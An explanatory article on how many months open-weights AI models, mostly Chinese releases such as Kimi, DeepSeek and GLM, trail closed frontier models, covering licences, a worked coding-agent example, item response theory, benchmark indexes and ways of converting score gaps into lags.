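# How far open-weights AI models trail the frontier in agentic coding

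## Open-weights models, coding agents and the origin of the 6–12 month figure

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text and solves practice problems well, and almost everything the model can do depends on them. A model is open-weights if its developer puts the numbers online for anyone to download. Developers of closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface (API). The best open-weights models of 2026 come mainly from Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the Kimi series) and Z.ai (the GLM series).

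Closed models have generally held the frontier, meaning the best score that any publicly available model has reached by a given date. Open-weights models have trailed it by a lag that people usually state in months. "Six to twelve months" became the common estimate, and people now apply it to coding agents, which do software work with little supervision. But the clearest early statement of the figure was about Chinese models, open or not, and came in a talk about software vulnerabilities.

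### What a download allows

Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, study its internals, train it further on their own data, or host it for paying customers. The developer cannot take the copy back. Meta's policy for its Llama models forbade military use, but TIME noted in November 2024 that such terms are hard to enforce after a download. Reuters had just reported that research institutions linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an old Llama model. The developer of a closed model can block a customer, change the model or retire it.

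Running the largest models takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, that is 2.8 terabytes, many times the memory of a single graphics processor, so a small team will probably rent access to it from a hosting company. The team still benefits from the open weights, because several hosts can compete to serve the same model.

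The same release shows why it matters when the weights come out. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to customers on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights for 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out that outside developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves until then. In practice, it was a closed model for those eleven days. Measuring the lag to the July 16 launch makes it eleven days shorter than measuring it to the July 27 date for the weights.

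"Open weights" also covers less than "open source". In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), who helped build the OLMo models, reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights. By that standard, OLMo is open source but DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM are not. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer to modify. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* recounts that nobody had a clear answer to what that form is for an AI system, so the organization had to work out a new definition. With the weights alone, a user can adjust a finished model but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the account of training data that the new definition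 requires.

Licences vary too. DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 carry the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell the model if they keep the licence notice. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 have custom terms. According to Lambert, companies that sell access to Kimi K3 need a separate agreement once they pass $20 million, and GLM-5.3's terms require a security review of companies above $10 billion. Courts have not yet tested much of this. These conditions seldom affect a programmer who wants a coding model on a private server, so licences play a small part in arguments about the lag.

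### One coding task, from request to tested change

In agentic coding, a model reads files, runs commands, edits code and checks results over many steps without a person directing each one. Suppose a shop in Tokyo lets its staff download the day's orders as a spreadsheet, and orders placed just after midnight appear under the previous day. A developer asks the model to fix the date in the export and add a test that would have caught the mistake.

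The model can only read and produce text. A second program, called the harness, does the rest, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. The harness sends the model the developer's request and a list of tools for tasks such as searching the project, opening a file, editing it and running a command. The model first outputs a short structured message that names a tool and its input, such as a project search for "export". The harness runs the search, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model.

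The next few rounds go the same way. The model calls for the file that builds the spreadsheet, which uses the server's clock, nine hours behind Tokyo. The model then writes a test to check that an order placed at half past midnight on 2 March appears under 2 March. The harness runs the test and it fails, which confirms the fault. The model writes an edit that converts the time, and the harness applies it and runs every test in the project. The new test passes, but an old one for the monthly sales report now fails because the report uses the same code. The model's next edit confines the conversion to the export, and all the tests pass. The model then outputs a summary with no tool call, so the harness stops the loop, and the developer reads the changes and accepts or rejects them.

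The model picks each step and writes the code, while the harness carries out the steps and keeps a record of them. The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness must resend the history each time, and must shorten or summarise it once it exceeds the amount of text the model can take in. The harness also determines which commands need a person's permission and when to abandon a task.

A coding result depends on both the model and its harness, so in a comparison of open and closed models, a weak harness can make a good model look poor. Each step of a coding job also builds on earlier ones. The Tokyo fix takes perhaps ten calls to the model, but a large job takes hundreds, and a misreading at the start can spoil everything after it unless a test happens to expose it. Two models that do about equally well on single questions may therefore perform differently on long jobs. Most of the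 early lag figures came from question-and-answer tests, so they may not hold for agents.

### Where the months came from

Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, published one of the first careful estimates of the gap in November 2024. TIME reported its finding that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. Epoch compared the computing power used to train the models and their scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in areas such as mathematics, general knowledge and logic. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. None of the types of test TIME lists requires a model to work through a software project.

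The Llama example also shows how much the measured lag depends on the question. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the same Llama model only 71 days behind at its release. He measured the time since the release of the first closed model that matched or beat Llama's score. Counting back 71 days leads to 13 May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o. Epoch's 16 months measure how long an open model took to catch up with GPT-4, which was older and weaker. Both figures can be right if Llama scored above the original GPT-4 and no higher than GPT-4o.

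In 2025 the estimates got smaller and shifted to Chinese models. Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, estimated in May that Chinese models trailed American ones by about three to six months. It used public Elo scores, which are usually based on people choosing the better of two answers. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) put the gap at less than three months, down from more than a year. Its index combined seven tests, two of which involved writing code, but none tested an agent working in a project like the Tokyo shop's. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI had told senior US officials it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. That figure is OpenAI's opinion of its own lead, and it covers all rivals, open or closed.

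Longer estimates returned in early 2026. In February, Lambert wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that the gap between open and closed models was holding at about six months and would most likely be six to nine months in the future. He meant overall quality, and he distrusted the averaged index that prompted the essay. Coding was the one field where he expected open models to stay close behind, because public code is plentiful and a computer can check whether a program works. The popular figure has since lost this exception. In April the US government's AI testing centre judged DeepSeek's newest model to be about eight months behind the leading American systems.

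On 5 May 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a finance-industry audience that Chinese models were six to twelve months behind Anthropic's. Others may have used the same range earlier. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*, Amodei was warning firms how long they had to repair their software before Chinese models equalled Mythos, an Anthropic model. He was therefore using an estimate of the current lag to forecast when Chinese models would catch up to Mythos. The two periods are the same only if Chinese models improve as fast as Anthropic's did over the same range of capability. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 considers the forecast more uncertain than the estimate of the lag.

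Amodei's use of the number helps explain its appeal. When the lag is given in months, people know how long they have to prepare. Epoch's researchers had made the same point in 2024, when they described the lag as time for governments and laboratories to study new capabilities before open models acquired them.

Measurements on cyber tasks supported a similar range. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran open and closed models on its own tests, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, narrowing to four to seven months for the open models of spring and early summer 2026. Estimates for general capability were already lower. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

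By the summer, the longer range had nonetheless become widely accepted. In June 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, assumed a lag of eight to twelve months for coding. In July, when Kimi K3 came out, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that American AI leaders and policymakers "took comfort" in estimates of six to twelve months, and suggested that this lead might have disappeared. None of these estimates was based on a measurement of how far open-weights models trail in agentic coding. The range seems to loosely span several estimates, from Lambert's half a year to Epoch's 2024 estimate of a year.

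### Open against closed, China against the United States

The six-to-twelve-month figure that Axios reported was for China's lag behind the United States. People easily confuse this with the gap between open and closed models because, as Epoch AI explains, nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights, while the American frontier is closed. Epoch found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen, and said this closely resembled the gap between open and closed models. Mozilla estimated that open models trailed closed ones by a little over four months in 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* presented that estimate as China's lag behind the US frontier.

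The open–closed gap has only recently overlapped with the gap between China and the United States. Until about the start of 2025, Meta almost always had the leading open models, so open and closed models competed largely within the American industry. Epoch's 2024 estimate of a one-year lag was based on Meta's Llama models and offers little evidence about Chinese ones.

There are still exceptions in both countries. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most popular open ones, has kept some of its flagships closed, including Qwen3-Max in 2025 and Qwen 3.6 Max later. A closed Chinese model counts towards China's position but doesn't help someone who wants to download weights. So far this has mattered less than it might have, because Qwen3-Max scored almost exactly the same on Epoch's index as an open-weights Qwen model from two months earlier. In the US, OpenAI released gpt-oss with open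 weights in August 2025, and Inkling and Amazon's Ergo followed in 2026.

The lag depends on which open-weights models a user can run. On 3 December 2026, Raschka put the best one, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the closed frontier on a general index, and the best American one, Ergo, about six months behind. The three-month lag applies to a company free to use any model, and the six-month lag to a government contractor that may not run Chinese models.

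Anthropic also makes this distinction in its policy position on open-weights models, treating Chinese capability and open weights as separate threats. It argues that restricting chip sales to China directly blocks the first but helps only indirectly with the second.

### The main releases

Five of the eight open-weights models below came out after May 2026, so Lambert's February estimate and Amodei's range both predate them. The dates are when the weights became public, as far as Epoch AI, Lambert and Raschka record them. Raschka's day counts also give the launch dates of Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Sizes count every parameter, although models of this kind use only a fraction of them for each piece of text. Ergo's label in Raschka's model gallery suggests it uses 55 billion at a time. A dash means the value is unconfirmed.

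| Open-weights model | Developer | Weights public | Total parameters | Licence | Closed flagships of about the same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | 20 January 2025 | 671 billion | MIT | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February 2025) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI, China | 6 November 2025 | about 1 trillion | modified MIT | GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 (13, 18 and 24 November 2025) |
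| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | 24 April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | MIT | GPT-5.5 (out by May 2026) |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | June 2026 | – | MIT | Claude Fable 5 (9 June 2026) |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | 27 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | custom | GPT-5.6 Sol (out by July 2026) |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | August 2026 | – | custom | Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 4 November 2026 | – | – | Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) |
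| Ergo | Amazon, United States | 1 December 2026 | about 1 trillion | – | Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) |

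## How a model's general capability is scored

To measure how many months an open model trails the closed frontier, researchers find when the frontier was at the open model's current level. This requires a scale that can compare models of different ages. A single benchmark does not work for long. Epoch AI observes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get so close to full marks that the test no longer separates them. A test hard enough for today's models can't separate older ones, because almost all of them score near zero on it.

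*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the past few years into three periods, each with its own tests. Up to 2024, these were school word problems, multiple-choice questions and programming exercises the size of a single function. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, they were replaced by competition mathematics and a set of PhD-level questions called Humanity's Last Exam. The current tests have agents write software, search the web and do office work. The analysis compares models only within a period, setting the period's best result to 100 and averaging four tests. In the first period, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Meta's Llama-2-70B scored 39.9. These scores can't be compared with those from the next period, which has different tests and a different best model.

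### Item response theory

To compare models across periods, researchers also have to measure the tests. Item response theory does this. It comes from education, where, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, it allowed comparisons between students who had sat exams of different difficulty. The simplest version has one number for each model and one for each task:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

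Here p is the probability that the model completes the task, θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. The function σ turns the difference θ − δ into a probability. When capability equals difficulty, p is 50%. It rises to 73% when capability is one unit above difficulty and falls to 27% when capability is one unit below.

Suppose model A has a capability of 0 and model B a capability of 2, and both attempt three coding tasks:

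| Task | Difficulty δ | Model A (θ = 0) | Model B (θ = 2) | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a typo on a web page | −4 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 1.6 |
| Fix the date in the Tokyo shop's export | 1 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 46.2 |
| Rewrite a payroll system in another language | 6 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 1.6 |

B is two units ahead of A on every row, but the gap is obvious only on the middle task. The two models would look nearly equal on a benchmark made entirely of typo fixes or entirely of payroll rewrites.

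In practice researchers see the success rates and have to work back to the capabilities. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success. On the Tokyo task it is 1 for B and −1 for A. Subtracting A's value from B's cancels the difficulty and leaves the gap in capability, which is 2. The typo and payroll tasks also give 2. Statisticians call this one-parameter form the Rasch model, and the textbook *AI Measurement Science* lists "test-free measurement" as one reason for its special status.

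This matters because models seldom take all the same tests. Suppose A attempts only the typo and the Tokyo fix, while B attempts only the Tokyo fix and the payroll system. A averages 63% and B averages 37%, so a plain average puts the weaker model well ahead. The formula still gives a gap of 2 because both models attempted the Tokyo fix. With enough such overlaps, researchers can compare even models that have no test in common.

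The estimates are much less reliable when a model scores near the top or bottom of a test. If A's success rate on typos rose from 98.2% to 99.2%, its estimated capability would rise by about 0.8. The same increase on the Tokyo task would raise it by only 0.05. Luck or a faulty question can easily change a score by that much.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applied this approach to published benchmark results, and Epoch AI publishes updated results as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind funded the paper and helped write it, and the index ranks Google DeepMind's models, but the index is Epoch's own product.

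The ECI works with whole benchmarks, so p becomes the score a model should get on one. It also adds a slope, α, for each benchmark:

p = σ(α[C − D])

C is the model's capability (its ECI score), and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope sets how quickly scores climb as models improve. Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. Two models eight ECI points apart, one just below that difficulty and one just above, would differ by about 16 percentage points on WeirdML and about 40 on ARC-AGI. The percentages alone could easily make the same capability gap look much larger in one field than in the other.

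Slopes differ partly because question difficulty varies more in some tests than in others. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test with questions of similar difficulty is very sensitive, but only to models near that level. A wider range of difficulty covers more models, but the results are noisier because there are few questions at each level.

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores models got on the benchmarks. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each number, and Epoch publishes the average with a 90% interval. The estimate does not use release dates or computing power. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index.

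Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and Epoch says a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Because all scores are fitted together, new results can slightly change old scores.

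### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis takes a simpler approach with its Intelligence Index. It runs a fixed set of tests itself, converts each result to a common range and takes a weighted average. Artificial Analysis lists nine tests in the current version, 5.0.1:

| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
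| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produces files for long business projects | 15% | yes |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Carries out office workflows across several apps | 5% | yes |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long documents | 5% | no |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes code in real open-source projects | 15% | yes |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes tasks by running commands | 10% | yes |
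| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out research workflows by running commands | 15% | yes |
| Science | CritPt v2 | Solves research-level physics problems | 10% | partly |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recalls facts and avoids inventing them | 15% | no |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answers expert exam questions | 10% | no |

Coding makes up a quarter of the index. Agentic work makes up 60%, or 70% if the physics problems are counted as agentic because models can run code while solving them. The index had no agentic tests until September 2025.

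A weighted average is easy to check, because anyone can trace a difference back to particular tests. But it makes no correction for difficulty, so when Artificial Analysis replaces an easy test with a hard one, scores fall even though the models are the same. Kimi K3's reported score rose slightly and then fell sharply between July and late October, which could be mistaken for a change in the model. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57 points in July, under version 4.1. Goodtech's *L'IA ouverte talonne les géants propriétaires* (2026) reported 59.7 by early September, under version 4.2. Schock's *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (2026) reported 44 in late October.

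The gap between models can also change from one index version to the next. Under version 4.3, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 on 27 October, Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but Kimi K3.1 Pro dropped to 46. The open–closed gap grew from 3 points to 12 within days, with no new model on either side. Version 5 added harder tests, included more unpublished ones and changed how the tests were weighted, so the totals alone cannot show which change mattered most. Because scores can change with the index version, Raschka records the version and date with every score in his model gallery.

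Artificial Analysis introduced a second scale, the Progress Index, along with version 5. It applies item response theory to the company's own tests, which the company says allows models released years apart to be compared. A harder test gets a higher difficulty value instead of pulling down every model's score, so the company can retire a saturated test and add a new one without starting a new scale. The Progress Index still depends on which tests the company chooses to run, just as the ECI depends on which benchmarks Epoch collects.

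### The scores in late 2026

The table gives differences in points. How many months a point corresponds to depends on how fast the frontier was rising at the time. A dash means the value is unconfirmed.

| Scale and date | Leading closed model | Leading open-weights model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | 7.8 |
| ECI, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 174 | – | – |
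| Intelligence Index v5, 27 October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 |
| Progress Index v1, 3 December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 368 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 337 | 31 |

The ECI rows come from Epoch AI, which also found that the gap averaged 8 points between January and May, two-fifths of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The 22-point difference between Kimi K2.6 (151.6) and Fable 5.2 (174) is not a fair measure of the gap, because Kimi K2.6 came out in April and Fable 5.2 in November. Epoch has also changed how it fits the index. Its May data include an error range for GPT-5, which the current method treats as a fixed point. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi mentions a preliminary, unofficial ECI score for Kimi K3 that fell exactly on the trend line for Chinese models.

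The Intelligence Index gap has barely changed since October. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro about 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. But on the day version 5 came out, Moonshot had not yet released the model's weights. The best models anyone could download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, which was 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and below the 36 scored by Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models. When Moonshot released Kimi's weights eight days later, the gap shrank by more than half.

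According to Raschka's figures, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weights model, scored 323 points on the Progress Index, 45 behind Fable 5.2 and 14 behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The two indexes use different units, so a 31-point gap on the Progress Index can't be compared directly with a 12-point gap on the Intelligence Index. Scores also depend on how much computation a model uses for each answer. Most leading models let the user choose this, and published comparisons generally use the highest setting. Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its highest effort and 35 at its lowest, where each task costs about a tenth as much. That 23-point difference is almost twice the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

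A high rank also doesn't mean a model is good enough for a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

### Kimi K3 and the trouble with a single number

Kimi K3 did unusually well in some fields and unusually badly in others. In July 2026 it took first place on Code Arena: Frontend, where people judge web pages built by models. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* gives its rating as 1,679, against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, a 48-point lead means people would prefer Kimi K3's page to Fable 5's about 57% of the time. But Kimi K3 solved only about 39% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, while some closed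 models were nearing 90%.

The ECI formula can't represent this pattern, because it gives a model with a higher C a higher expected score on every benchmark, whatever the slope. It therefore treats a model that leads in one field and trails badly in another as an average model with noisy results. In this case the ECI also omits the favourable results. Epoch needs scores between 0 and 1, so it excludes Elo ratings such as Code Arena's, but it includes FrontierMath. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

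Composite scores built from different tests rank the models in different orders. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in July, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* acknowledges that the model trails both overall. A month later, Cloutier and colleagues ranked Kimi K3 above Fable 5 on their average of four agentic tests, though they still preferred Fable 5 for their own daily work.

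Kimi K3.1 Pro is uneven too. Most of its 12-point gap to Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index comes from three tests that don't measure software engineering. It scored 37% against 68% for Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond, 34% against 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science and 45% against 61% on CritPt. After weighting, these shortfalls add up to about eight and a half index points. On the two coding tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%, but scored no higher than 28% on FrontierCode 2.0, the best open-weights result, against 46% for Opus 5.5. The general gap is therefore a poor guide to the coding gap, and even "coding" may be too broad a category.

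One remedy is to give each model several capability scores. *A four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index* scores four skills separately, so a model can be strong in one and weak in another. Estimating more scores requires more data, though, and many models have results on only a few benchmarks.

To address this, Epoch calculates separate indices for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity. For the first two, *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates the models' capabilities using only the benchmarks in that field. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical 160 model, but less well elsewhere. These indices can show whether open models are stronger at software than their general scores suggest, but not whether software engineering has advanced faster than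 mathematics, because Epoch scales both to rise at the same pace as the general index.

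## How a gap in scores becomes a lag in months

On a chart of the best scores over time, the line for open-weights models is usually below the line for closed models. The vertical gap between them is the difference in points on a given day. The horizontal gap is the time since closed models first reached the current best open-weights score. When people say that open models are some months behind, they normally mean the horizontal gap.

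On 28 May 2026, the best closed model on Epoch AI's ECI was GPT-5.5 Pro, at 159.35, and the best open-weights model was Kimi K2.6, at 151.60, so the vertical gap was 7.75 points. The first closed model to score at least 151.60 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.45. It came out on 18 November 2025, 191 days before 28 May, so the horizontal gap was a little over six months.

In symbols, let S be the score of the best open-weights model on day t, and let T(S) be the first day on which a closed model scored S or more. Then

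lag on day t = t − T(S)

This is the backward-looking lag, which can be measured without a forecast because both dates are in the past. The forward-looking lag is the time open models will need to reach today's closed frontier, and it depends on how fast they improve from here.

### Why the lag changes from day to day

While the same open model stays in the lead, T(S) stays where it is and the lag grows by one day every day. When a better open model comes out, S rises, T(S) moves to a later date and the lag drops at once. This happened in April 2026, when Kimi K2.6 replaced GLM-5.1:

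| Day | Best open-weights model | First closed model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 April 2026 | GLM-5.1, 149.94 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 255 days |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6, 151.60 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 153 days |
| 28 May 2026 | Kimi K2.6, 151.60 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 191 days |

The lag fell by more than three months overnight, then regained over a third of that in the next 38 days.

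An open model's lag is therefore lowest on the day it is released. Suppose a new open model arrives every four months and matches a closed model that is then two months old. The lag is two months on release day, almost six on the day before the next release, and four on average, so someone who measures it only on release days will report two months instead of four.

A closed release does not immediately change the backward-looking lag, so the lag can be short even just after a large jump at the frontier. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, the gap in scores grew, but the date on which closed models had first matched the best open model stayed the same. By Raschka's count, the lag was 69 days with or without Fable 5.2. The release will affect the lag only later, if open models take a long time to match it.

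### How fast the frontier rises

If the closed frontier rose in a straight line, anyone could convert points to months by dividing:

lag in months ≈ 12 × (gap in points) / (points gained per year)

Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the older, non-reasoning models. An eight-point gap equals a lag of 16 months at the old pace and about 7 months at the new one, so the lag in months can halve without open models getting any closer in points. The faster pace may explain part of the drop from the year-long lags of 2024, although Epoch did not use the ECI for its estimate that year.

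The pace of improvement has probably increased again. Epoch scored Claude Fable 5 at 162.48 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 at 174 in November, a rate of about 27 points a year. At that rate, an eight-point gap would be a lag of only three and a half months, though five months is a short period for estimating an annual rate.

When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that a 5-point gain corresponded to a rough doubling in the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the research group METR. If that still holds, a model 8 points ahead can handle tasks about three times as long.

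### Epoch AI's estimates: three months, four months or six

Epoch AI's study of May 2026 is the most careful published estimate of the lag in general capability. It covers every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and works as follows:

1. For each day, find the open-weights model with the highest ECI score among those already released.
2. Look back through the models that have held the overall record, and find the most recent date on which the record holder was not significantly better than this open model.
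3. Count the days since that date.
4. Average the result over all the days.

The words "not significantly better" in the second step make a large difference. An ECI score is an estimate based on a limited number of benchmark results, so Epoch uses the bootstrap to estimate how much it might vary. Epoch draws a new set of results at random from the real ones, putting each back before drawing the next, so some results appear several times and others not at all. It then refits the whole index to the new set. Repeating this many times gives each model a range of scores.

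Epoch compares two models within each round, because the same draw of benchmarks affects both. If the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the rounds, Epoch counts it as having caught up. For example, if an open model beats one closed model in 80 of 1,000 rounds and a newer one in 20, Epoch counts it as having caught up only with the older model, even though the older model scored higher in 92% of the rounds.

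The average lag by this rule was four months. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rises to six months. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

Simple division gives a check on these numbers. An eight-point gap divided by 14 points a year is 6.9 months, which is close to six but far from four. Most of the difference from four comes from the 5% rule, which counts an open model as equal to a closed one even if it trails by a few points. The frontier gains 4.7 points in four months, so the rule in effect removes about three points from the gap. The remaining month is within the error of this rough check, because the frontier rises in steps and the 14-point rate comes from a longer period and a later version of the scores.

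Six to seven months is therefore the better single estimate of how far behind open models were in early 2026, and four months is close to the lowest figure consistent with the data. The 5% rule also favours models with few test results, because their scores vary more from round to round and they can more easily come out ahead in 5% of rounds.

But under the stricter rule, a tiny change in scores can shift the lag by months, which the 5% rule was presumably meant to prevent. In the table above, GLM-5.1 missed GPT-5's score by 0.06 points, which put its match back in August 2025. By September 2026, Epoch had refitted the index and GLM-5.1 had gained 0.91 points, much less than the margin of error but enough to pass both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. With the new scores, its lag on 19 April was 152 days instead of 255.

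The same refit raised GPT-5.5 Pro to 161.71 and lowered Kimi K2.6 to 151.00, which widened the gap between their scores on 28 May from 7.75 points to 10.71. Kimi K2.6's lag stayed at 191 days because Gemini 3 Pro was still the first closed model to pass it. Neither measure is stable enough for a difference of a few weeks, or a point or two, to mean much.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged by an average of three months since January 2023. The more precise estimate was 3.5 months, though anything from 1.1 to 5.3 months fell within its 90% interval. Epoch AI put the gap in scores at 7 points, with an uncertainty range of 0 to 14. In some months there was no gap. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the version of the index used then, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

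Epoch called the new figure of four months slightly larger than the old one, but it had also changed the method. The October study averaged over scores. For each score that open models had reached, it measured how much later they reached it than closed models. DeepSeek-V2, for instance, counted as catching up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, with a score of 125 against 126. The average left out scores that open models had not yet reached, including the time they had already trailed on them. The May study averages over days and includes that time. Its method would probably have given a higher figure for the earlier period too, so the two estimates are weak evidence that the lag grew.

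Both studies depend on which models have scores, since an open model can't shorten the measured lag until someone has tested it. In October, Epoch noted that the gap probably looked larger than it was, because recent open models such as gpt-oss-120b did not have enough results for an ECI score.

### Which date to count to

Raschka's calculation of December 2026 uses a simpler rule, with no allowance for error in the scores. On the Progress Index, the first closed model to match Kimi K3.1 Pro was Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. The lag then depends on the date at the other end:

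| Counting from 1 September 2026 to | Lag |
|---|---|
| 23 October, when Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers | 52 days |
| 4 November, when the weights became public | 64 days |
| 3 December, when Raschka published his comparison | 93 days |

All three figures are correct, though the longest is nearly twice the shortest. The 52-day figure is the best for judging how far Moonshot is behind Anthropic, because it runs between the dates on which customers could first use each company's model, which for Fable 5.1 was 1 September. A company that wanted to run Moonshot's model on its own servers had to wait 64 days. The 93-day figure describes the state of open models on a particular day, which is what Epoch's method averages.

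In the twelve days between the first two dates, Moonshot had promised to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro but had not yet done so, as had happened with Kimi K3 in July. Artificial Analysis could still test the model through Moonshot's API and, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, had already scored it by the evening of the launch. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, therefore slightly overstated the problem in writing that nobody outside the company could check its benchmark results until the weights came out.

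News reports often don't make this distinction. On 16 July, Fortune (2026) described Kimi K3 as the largest open-weights language model "available today", although nobody could download it for another eleven days.

Raschka's figures for other models' lags when their weights were released range from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 175 for Amazon's Ergo, with DeepSeek-R1 at 130 and Kimi K3 at 95. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used the Intelligence Index to measure the lag at release of the 23 open models that had each beaten every open model before them. The longest lag was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and the shortest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. GLM-5.2, the best open model when he collected the data in June, was 3.4 months behind. Because all these lags are measured on release day, they leave out the lag's growth between releases,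 and their average would be lower than an average taken over every day.

### One model, several lags

The choice of index can affect the lag even more than the date does. On the Intelligence Index, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was 2.2 months old when V4 Pro was released. On the ECI, Epoch's September scores put V4 Pro slightly below GPT-5, which was eight and a half months old on that release date.

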